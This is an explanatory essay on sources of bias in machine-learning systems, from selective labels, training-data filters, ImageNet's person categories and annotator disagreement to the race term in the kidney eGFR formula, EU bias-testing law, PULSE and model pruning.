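The company knows how its past hires performed but not how the people it rejected would have performed. A bank likewise has repayment records only for the people it lent to. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes this situation, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have labels.

Suppose 100 people with a long employment gap apply, and managers hire the 20 who impress them most at interview. Sixteen of the 20 do well. Of the 80 whom the managers rejected, 32 would also have done well, though nobody can know this. The true success rate for applicants with a gap is 48 in 100, but the files show 16 in 20. If the interview isn't among the model's features, the model will learn that 80% of people with gaps succeed, which overestimates the group. It could easily have underestimated the group if the managers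 had hired people with gaps mainly through friends and chosen badly.

Testing the model on held-back records won't reveal this either, because those records also cover only people the company hired. A warning sign is that the model will score many people of a kind the institution has hardly ever accepted. More files on past hires would not help, but the company could hire a small random sample of applicants near the borderline and see how they do. This approach is expensive for lenders, because some of the loans won't be repaid, and hard to defend in bail or parole decisions, because someone dangerous might be released.

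Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to avoid the experiment in courts where judges differ in strictness but receive broadly similar cases. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because they know whether those people reoffended. They count the defendants the model rates riskiest as detained, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then compare the reoffending rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. The method cannot assess a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

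### Filters that decide what counts as good text

Developers of language models, by contrast, have far more text than they want. Much of the web is spam, menus and pornography, so developers write filters to remove it, which requires them to decide what counts as good text.

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Google made the C4 training set from a 2019 copy of the web, removing every page that contained any of about 400 words. The list came from the picture agency Shutterstock, whose staff used it to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Because such a filter ignores context, it can remove a clinic's advice page, or a page where gay men discuss their lives, for containing the same word as a pornographic page.

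*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 paper by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, examined the pages that the list had removed. Only about 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. The others included pages about medicine, science and law. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. It also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A program had guessed the dialect of each page, so the percentages are approximate, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

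Other filters learn what good text looks like from examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish favoured sources, such as Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, from ordinary web pages, and mostly kept pages that resembled the favoured sources. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter in 2022 for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. They also found that the filter's scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary prizes. The filter had apparently learned to recognise a style and a set of topics, and the people who write that way are not representative of the public.

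Research on newer filters has found similar effects. For the 2024 study *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues applied ten quality and language filters to 10.3 million descriptions that website owners had written of themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected text by subject. Filters meant to keep only English also removed some English text from certain parts of the world.

Developers have also begun to use language models to filter training data. For FineWeb-Edu, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, a language model graded about 460,000 pages for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a smaller classifier to predict those grades and used it to filter the whole collection, keeping about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Models trained on the filtered text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is a good reason to filter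 this way. But a page of neighbourhood gossip in dialect will get a low grade, however well it shows the way people talk there. The leading AI companies rarely publish their filters, so outsiders have to study open ones and guess how far the results apply to the others.

A developer can find these losses by keeping a sample of the discarded text and checking who wrote it and what it was about. Narrowing the rule that discarded the text may be enough to fix them without collecting new data.

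### What more data repairs

Adding people to the training data works best when the problem is under-representation. The voice system would probably improve a good deal if its developers recorded more drivers with the rare accent. In face recognition, Western programs have done better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces, which also suggests that training data matters.

Training on equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, though. One dataset, BUPT-Balancedface, has the same number of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces. Later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame, so the training material was still unequal. The Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced training data still gave unequal accuracy, and some in which a less balanced set gave fairer results. NIST's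 *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training as one possible cause of false matches, but says they arise mainly from anatomical similarity between faces, even in flawless photographs. Poor lighting of dark skin mostly causes missed matches instead, and a better camera may reduce those more than a bigger dataset would.

The Federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Three, Toshiba, Idemia and ROC, narrowed the gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps widened, and the other four companies had mixed results. A company can evidently narrow these gaps if it tries, but better overall accuracy won't necessarily do so.

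Collecting more data does not correct for an unfair history or a poorly chosen prediction target, because a larger dataset would reproduce the same problem. When a company responds to a complaint about bias by promising more diverse data, that data may not fix the problem if no one was missing from the original dataset.

### What it costs to collect more

Developers built most large face datasets without asking the people in them. MS-Celeb-1M, which many academic systems were trained on, has ten million images of about 100,000 people, gathered from the web. Adding underrepresented groups by the same method means taking more photographs of people who never agreed to it. African Americans have particular reason to object, because Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that they were more likely than others to be subjected to face-recognition searches.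 If their photographs make such a program more accurate, they will also make it more effective for police surveillance of African Americans.

Collection can be unfair even when people are paid. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had offered $5 gift cards for face scans, targeting people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and that some had misled people about the purpose. Google wanted the scans so that its phones would recognise a wider range of faces. Testing also intrudes on privacy, because a developer can't calculate error rates by ethnicity or disability without finding out, or guessing, who belongs to which group.

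Sony AI, Sony's research arm, tried to collect images responsibly for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it described in *Nature* in 2025. The set has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony told participants about the project and its risks before they consented, and paid them. Participants also described themselves, so developers don't have to guess their characteristics from a photograph. The researchers compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and concluded that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent, as Nature Asia reports. They also acknowledged that it was difficult and expensive to make. It took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025).

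Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who skipped checks for bias because they had no responsibly collected images to test on. FHIBE provides such images, so developers no longer have that excuse. But it is a test set. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, say Sony created it to evaluate fairness, and it has about a thousandth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M, far too few to replace the scraped collections in training. It also covers two thousand people across 81 places, or about 25 per place on average, so a developer who wants an error rate for older women from one country will need to find more of them and ask for their consent.

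## Defining the categories and labelling people

A person can be in the training data and still be recorded wrongly, because someone decided in advance what there was to record. Suppose the delivery company trains a program to read what applicants write about gaps in their employment and to sort each explanation into one of three classes: study, illness or unemployment. One applicant writes that she spent the year looking after her mother. The model works out a raw score z for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

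probability of a class = e^(z for that class) / (sum of e^z over all the classes)

If the raw scores are 0.2 for study, 1.1 for illness and 0.9 for unemployment, the probabilities are 18%, 45% and 37%, and the company will record that she was ill. The formula makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 100% whatever she writes, so a class that isn't on the list can't get any. The 45% at least suggests some doubt. If she had mentioned taking her mother to hospital, the program might have given the wrong answer a probability of 95%.

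The developers could add a class called "other", but they would need examples to train it on, and the class would group carers with people who had been in prison or had sailed round the world. Other classifiers give a separate yes or no for each class. Many filters that check messages to chatbots work this way and treat a message as safe if every result is no. If a filter's developers leave a kind of harm off the list, the filter will tend to pass it as safe.

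Even a short list of categories depends on many assumptions. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe a 1998 set of photographs in which ten Japanese women make seven expressions: happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and neutral. A program trained on these photographs will assign one of the seven labels to any face, even if the person is bored. The women were also acting, so the program learns how people look when asked to look angry.

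### How a list gains authority

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications that most people had stopped noticing, such as the International Classification of Diseases. They argue that a classification usually gains authority because institutions build it into forms, software and payment rules, not because someone has proved it right. Other people then produce records that use it, and changing it soon becomes expensive. For example, a doctor who is unsure why an old man died still has to write a cause on the certificate. A clerk turns the cause into a code, a statistics office counts the codes, and a health ministry plans its spending from the counts without seeing the doctor's doubt. Changing the codes would also make this year's deaths hard to compare with last year's, which gives everyone a reason to keep them.

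Bowker and Star thought people could not do without categories, and some of the people they studied wanted more of them. Researchers in Iowa drew up a list of what nurses do, partly so that hospitals would record and value work that had never appeared in their accounts. But managers could then measure that work, and anything the list left out became even easier to overlook.

Libraries give a simpler example. According to Crawford and Paglen, the Library of Congress filed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until a campaign by librarians got the heading changed in 1972. The catalogue classed homosexuality as abnormal without giving readers any argument for that view.

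Developers can copy an existing list in minutes, along with judgements that its authors made for another purpose.

### The people in ImageNet

ImageNet, first presented in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that did much to make modern image recognition possible. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University began in the 1980s. They typed its nouns into image search engines, then paid online workers to check the results. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a page of pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched.

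WordNet includes insults, as a record of English should. The ImageNet team removed the words that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many slurs had no such mark. The full collection ended up with 2,832 categories of people, including "debtor", "hypocrite" and "loser". Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled as a failure, and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". Workers were asked whether a picture showed a snob, without being asked whether snobbery can be seen in a picture at all.

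In 2019 Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see what the model called them. They included the insulting labels deliberately, to show people how such systems label them. Most models trained on ImageNet would not have produced these insults, because researchers mainly use a subset of 1,000 categories in which the only kinds of people are scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. A hostile reply, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), also objects that Crawford and Paglen treat collections as one thing called a "training set", although they differ in purpose and in whether the people in them consented. That is a fair objection to the essay's general claims, but it does not affect the criticism of ImageNet's labels.

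ImageNet's own team had already begun reviewing its categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to flag every category that was offensive, or that could offend if applied wrongly. The students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories. These included slurs, but also harmless terms such as "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon", which are risky for a machine to apply to a stranger's face.

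### Whether a photograph can show it

That left 1,239 categories that the students thought inoffensive. Yang and colleagues point out that a category can be inoffensive even if nobody can tell from a photograph who belongs in it. Nobody can see that someone is a philanthropist, for example. Search engines still return pictures for such words, and they return the most distinctive ones. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, the workers confirm that the pictures fit, and a model trained on them learns to associate Bahamians with traditional costume.

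The team therefore ran a separate test. Online workers rated how easily each word called up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the team recommended keeping only categories that averaged at least 4. Another 1,081 failed:

2,832 − 1,593 − 1,081 = 158

The ImageNet team (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories, which would leave 130, but Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, counted 158 in the new release. Their count implies that 2,674 were removed, which matches the fall in the total number of categories from 21,841 to 19,167.

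The rating is a proxy, and sometimes a poor one. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because workers thought of their own daughters, but a photograph can't show that a woman is a daughter. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.7 while "peasant" scored 3.36, which suggests that workers marked down words they didn't know. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Luccioni and Crawford add that "friend" and "stranger" were kept, although each describes a relation to somebody outside the picture. They would prefer that developers stop assigning identities to people from photographs altogether.

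Low accuracy is only a weak sign that a category describes something pictures can't show. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on the categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on the rest. It scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because most of the pictures were of old artefacts mislabelled as people.

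Cleaning up the official list also had little effect on models already in circulation. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image models in a widely used library, including 20 trained after the new release. Only one of the 65 used that release. The others used older copies or versions that companies such as Google and Microsoft kept for themselves. Someone buying an image system today would need to ask which version it was trained on, and the seller might not know.

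### When nobody can say what belongs in the category

Unlike "snob", the categories in chatbot safety filters are necessary, but some are hard to define. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) compared filters with between about 4 million and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The filters sorted harmful messages into seven categories. They did fairly well on physical harm and sexual content, but badly on "harmful advice".

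The usual measure, F1, combines precision with recall, which is the share of the true cases that a model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For harmful advice, F1 was about 0.20 and recall about 0.14. In a test with 100 messages labelled as harmful advice, a filter with these scores would find 14 of them. It would flag about 40 messages in all, so its precision would be about 0.35. The largest filter did about as badly as one roughly 2,000 times smaller.

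The researchers blame the category, which they had widened from a public standard's one for specialised medical, legal and financial advice to include any harm done through advice. A message asking for tips on hiding income from the tax office might count as harmful advice or as fraud, which comes under "illicit acts". It also looks much like an ordinary tax question. The filters mostly labelled such messages safe or put them under illicit acts. The researchers propose returning to the narrower category and classifying advice on committing a crime under that crime.

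That is probably right, but the comparison between large and small models is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The small filters learned from labels supplied by the largest one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, so they would tend to share its blind spots. Llama Guard 3 answers in its own codes, which cover specialised advice but not the wider category, so the small filters can't have seen many examples of what the researchers had added. On a more balanced set of messages drawn from the public standard, the better filters scored between 0.29 and 0.42 on harmful advice, hardly worse than on illicit acts. The researchers also haven't checked how well the test's labels match human judgement. A developer can still learn from the result that a larger model may not help, and that two people should try applying a definition to the same hundred messages before anyone trains a model on it.

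### Who does the labelling

Even when a category is clearly defined, people disagree about what belongs in it, partly depending on who they are. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that workers had labelled for hate speech. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. When the researchers told workers that a tweet was probably in that dialect, fewer of them labelled it offensive, so better instructions can reduce the problem with little extra work.

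In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked labellers about their beliefs. Those who were more conservative or agreed more with racist statements were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In 2023, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens analysed ratings from 1,484 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and race. They found that ratings varied with education as well as with more familiar characteristics.

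Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which can remove a minority's judgement altogether. Imagine a post that 90% of one group find insulting and 20% of everyone else do, and suppose the group makes up a fifth of the labellers. The chance that a randomly chosen labeller calls the post insulting is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

The post has about a 27% chance of getting the label "insulting" with three labellers, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance with 101. Hiring more people from the same pool makes the label more stable and brings it closer to what the larger group thinks.

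One labeller from each group cannot speak for the rest. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how individual labellers would rate toxic comments, and giving the model their age, gender, education and sexuality did not significantly improve its predictions. Groups differ on average, but people within a group also differ a great deal. The 12 students who reviewed ImageNet came from four countries and one university department, and another dozen would surely have flagged a somewhat different list.

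A developer can keep every individual rating instead of only the most common one, and then decide whose judgement the system should follow. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built *Jury Learning*, a tool that lets the developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and then predicts its verdict. When they asked moderators of online discussions to choose the juries, 14% of the classifications changed. It seems reasonable to give members of a group more weight when classifying insults aimed at that group, but this is a value judgement, as is counting every vote equally.

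### Leaving out a protected characteristic

Removing a characteristic such as sex or race from a system's data doesn't prevent discrimination if proxies for it remain, though developers often cite the removal in the system's defence. The care-management algorithm didn't use race, but it still passed over sicker Black patients. In the CV tool, years out of work acted as a proxy for sex.

Suppose the delivery company has files on 500 women and 500 men who work equally well. Two hundred of the women and 50 of the men once took a year out. The managers rate women half a grade too low and ignore gaps. A model that includes sex as a feature will learn to take off half a grade for being a woman and nothing for a gap. The developers then delete that feature and retrain the model.

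| | Women | Men | Average effect of the managers' prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap | 200 | 50 | −0.4 of a grade |
| Without a gap | 300 | 450 | −0.2 of a grade |

The model now lowers the predicted rating by a fifth of a grade for anyone with a gap. Women's predicted ratings are 0.06 of a grade lower than men's on average, so the deletion has removed most of the difference in this example. But real files also include first names, part-time posts and sports clubs, and a model with enough of these details can reproduce much of the original half-grade difference. The 50 men with gaps also get lower predicted ratings, although the managers never marked them down for their gaps.

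Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed an alternative in 2011. Developers include sex in the model during training, so that the sex variable, rather than the gap variable, absorbs the effect of the managers' prejudice. They then give every applicant the same value for sex when scoring. In the example this removes the whole difference, but only because the managers' prejudice had nothing to do with gaps. The law may also forbid employers to train a model on sex.

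Without the characteristic, nobody can measure a disparity either. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the care algorithm because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Some developers guess the characteristic from names or addresses instead, but wrong guesses tend to hide differences. Suppose a system flags 10% of one group and 20% of another equally large one, and the developers put one in five members of each group in the wrong group. If those mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, the measured rates will be 12% and 18%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

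Recording people's characteristics has its own drawbacks, especially when someone else assigns them. Yang and colleagues had workers label the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet, to see who was missing. They decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, and planned a tool that would let other researchers rebalance a category without seeing those labels.

### Race in the kidney formula

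American medicine has recently taken race out of one of its most widely used formulas, and the results show why neither keeping nor deleting it is a neutral choice. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors measure creatinine and use it to estimate how fast the kidneys filter, a figure known as the eGFR. For a man with raised creatinine, the formula that came into use in 2009 was

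eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Its designers added the last factor because Black participants in their studies had, on average, better kidney function than others with the same creatinine. The version published in 2021 drops it and adjusts the other numbers to fit:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Under the 2009 formula for estimating kidney function (eGFR), a 50-year-old white man with a creatinine of 3.8 milligrams per decilitre has an eGFR of 17.4, while a Black man of the same age and creatinine level has one of 20.2. Under the 2021 formula, both get 18.5. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20. Under the old formula, the white man's wait could begin, but the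 Black man had to get sicker first. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the cut-off sooner if doctors had left race out of the calculation.

The new formula isn't more accurate across groups. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the estimates with direct measurements and reported these median errors, in the same units as the eGFR:

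| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The difference between the groups' errors has grown from 3.2 to 7.5, so the statistical bias is now larger by the standard of equal accuracy. The typical error for Black patients is about as large as before, but it is now in the opposite direction, so it no longer keeps them waiting for a kidney.

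Whether that is an improvement depends on what the doctor uses the figure for. Doctors also use it to set the doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, and a low estimate can mean a smaller dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation of ten cancer drugs for 340 Black patients. When the race factor was deleted, the number of patients whom the rules would exclude or give an adjusted dose rose by between 61% and 163%, depending on the drug. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers deleted the factor from the 2009 formula, and doing so lowers the estimates more than switching to the 2021 formula does.

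Both formulas still treat women and men differently because women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, an argument that resembles the old one for race. But race is a much vaguer category than sex, and its boundaries change from country to country. The 2009 formula multiplied by 1.159 or by 1, and gave no guidance on a patient with one Black parent. If race was standing in for something about the body, measuring the body is a better solution than arguing over the factor. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gives estimates whose accuracy did not depend on recorded race, according to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*.

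### Putting the lost years back

The network that runs the US transplant system banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022. The number of Black patients joining the waiting list barely changed at first. HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* reports 6,605 in the six months before the change and 6,629 in the six months after. The ban also didn't help those already on the list, who had lost time under the old formula.

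From 5 January 2023, the US transplant network had hospitals work out when each Black patient would have qualified without the race factor, and add the difference to their waiting time (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). A study published in March 2026 found that more than 21,000 people had received credit, typically about 1.7 years, and that the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of those credited received a kidney during the study, and that the transplant rate for other patients didn't change significantly. The study was not a randomised experiment, and some of the 7,484 would have had a transplant anyway.

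*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for credit. Only 109 received it, and 104 got none because they had no laboratory records old enough to prove their case. Credit also can't help patients who never reached the waiting list, a problem that a specialist quoted by ConsultantLive called the remaining challenge.

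To undo the harm a race-based formula had caused, hospitals had to look up which of their patients were Black. A health system that had deleted race from its records along with the formula could not have identified those patients.

### When different treatment is correct

Chatbot developers have often assumed that a fair model gives the same answer whatever group a question mentions. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a chatbot that gives the same answer for both is wrong. Calling Muslims terrorists is also worse than calling girls terrorists, because it repeats an accusation that Muslims actually suffer from.

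The question about the draft has a factual answer, while the comparison of insults rests on a judgement about harm that a developer has to defend. Wang and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of question from each other and from tests of whether a model associates a group with some trait. They wrote 16,000 questions, some calling for groups to be treated differently and others for equal treatment, and tested ten models on them. Models that did well on existing fairness tests could do badly on these questions, and common methods of reducing bias sometimes made models worse at distinguishing between groups when they should.

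Google's Gemini chatbot failed publicly in February 2024 when it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Varying people's race is sensible when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, but wrong when the user asks about a particular army. A developer who claims that a model treats all groups alike should therefore expect to be asked when it should treat them differently.

### What European law allows

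Data protection law restricts how a European company can test for racial bias, because it forbids using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not included, so testing for bias by sex or age is legally easier.

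The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for choosing job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which can exclude some groups from a service.

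The use must be "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. Europe's data protection authorities had urged legislators to keep that standard, as the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026) reports, and the final agreement restored it. EU AI Act's *Article 4a* also sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
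- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets to see it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed this data and why nothing else would have worked.

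Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. The article permits everyone else to look for it but expressly does not require them to, so a company that does not want to find bias can still choose not to check.

The delivery company could use the exception to ask applicants about their ethnicity and compare the CV tool's scores between groups. The ban on access by other parties would make it hard to let a university repeat the analysis. The rule on deletion protects applicants from later misuse of their data, but the company would have to ask again if it retrained the tool. If a fault came to light years later, as it did with the kidney formula, the records showing whom to compensate might no longer exist.

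## Choosing and training the model

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns tiny pictures of faces into sharp ones. It produced the face of a white man. Two prominent researchers then argued in public about whether the training data explained the result. Their argument matters because developers who have settled on a target, data and categories still have to decide what kind of model to train, what error to minimise, and how much to shrink the model before using it.

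### What LeCun and Gebru said

Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University described the program in *PULSE* (2020). Many sharp pictures of faces shrink to the same 16-by-16-pixel picture, so no program can determine which of them was the original. PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the small picture when shrunk. StyleGAN was trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr.

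Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and listed the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system as others. But he maintained that the data was to blame in this case, and thought it had become the main source of bias generally, since modern networks learn from raw pixels instead of features designed by engineers. His preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of each category during training. One critic pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice.

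Gebru objected to treating bias as only a technical problem. In the tutorial she had told LeCun to watch, quoted by VentureBeat, she says that "fairness is about society as well". PULSE generates a made-up face that fits a blurred image, so police who relied on it could pursue the wrong man, whatever his colour, even if the model were trained on better data.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on such disputes, separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. To locate the bias in PULSE, Menon and colleagues widened the range of faces it searched and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to help. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing a study in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black. This supports LeCun on where the bias was located, but the team had chosen to use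 StyleGAN because of the quality of its pictures.

### Two programs with the same data

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) tested the question on cats and dogs, a clearer distinction than race. They trained a version of StyleGAN on pictures that were 80% dogs and 20% cats. Then they shrank 625 other pictures, in the same proportions, to 8 by 8 pixels and used two programs to restore them.

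| | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |

Cats made up 20% of the originals, 5% of PULSE's results and 18% of the other program's.

The two programs handle doubt differently. Suppose a cat would produce a particular blur twice as often as a dog would. Dogs are four times as common in the data, so

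probability of a dog = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 67%

A program that always gives the most likely answer will draw a dog from every such blur, and PULSE came close to doing this. Posterior sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would draw a cat one time in three. Posterior sampling isn't fair by every standard either. It made a similar number of mistakes on each animal, so it got 56% of the cats wrong but only 12% of the dogs.

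When Jalal and colleagues trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, PULSE's mistakes were split mostly evenly between the two. So LeCun was right that balanced data can remove most of this problem, though the method had also made it much worse than it had to be given the data, as his critics argued.

### One rule for two groups

Balancing the data doesn't always work well. Training usually minimises average error, so the model can perform poorly for a small group even when the records are complete and correct.

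Suppose the delivery company has files on 900 supervisors who came from warehouses and 100 who came from building sites. The model uses one feature, whether the person changed jobs often, and half of each group did. Warehouse workers who rarely change jobs tend to make better supervisors, and a rule that favours them is right 80% of the time. On building sites, short contracts are normal and the best workers get the most offers, so the same rule is right only 30% of the time and the opposite rule is right 70% of the time.

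| | Errors, warehouse (900) | Errors, building sites (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour people who stay put | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Favour people who move often | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| A separate rule for each trade | 180 | 30 | 210 |

If the model has no information about trade, training will produce the first rule. The company can then report 75% accuracy for a model that is wrong about 70% of the builders. Training on ten times as many files in the same proportions would produce the same rule. Training on equal numbers of files from each trade would too, because with 500 of each, the first rule makes 450 errors and the second makes 550.

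A model that can combine trade with frequency of moves, such as a decision tree, can learn the separate rules. Adding trade as a feature isn't enough if the model only adds up weighted features, as the CV tool does. Such a model could raise or lower every builder's score by the same amount, but frequent moves would still count against them. At best it would treat all builders alike and be right about half of them.

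The developers could also train the model to minimise the error rate of the worst-served group instead of the average error. If the model had no information about trade, this would cut the builders' error rate from 70% to 50% but raise the warehouse workers' from 20% to 50%, because the model could do no better than guess. Few employers would want that. Separate rules for each group would help both, but if the groups were women and men, the law might forbid them.

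### Shrinking the model

Developers often compress a trained model so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. They can prune it (remove weights or whole layers) or quantise it (store each weight less precisely). Either can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that choices like these can add to the harm, and that changing them may be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

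Some of the evidence comes from earlier experiments by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019). In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, they removed 90% of the weights from models that sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. Overall accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 categories the change differed significantly from the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. Quantising the weights to eight bits had a significant effect on only 119 categories.

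Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested a model that decides whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of its training pictures. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the model called blond, rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. These increases were small in absolute terms, from about 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Age made a clearer difference, with errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for young men.

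Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech recognition model that processes sound, and retrained the connecting part each time. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words.

| Layers removed (of 32) | Everyone | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
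| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% |

Removing two layers would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only the average, but it made the model worse for the group it already served worst. Removing eight widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Both groups' error rates nearly doubled, though, so the ratio between them stayed at about two to one. On a second set of recordings, the gaps between accents didn't clearly widen.

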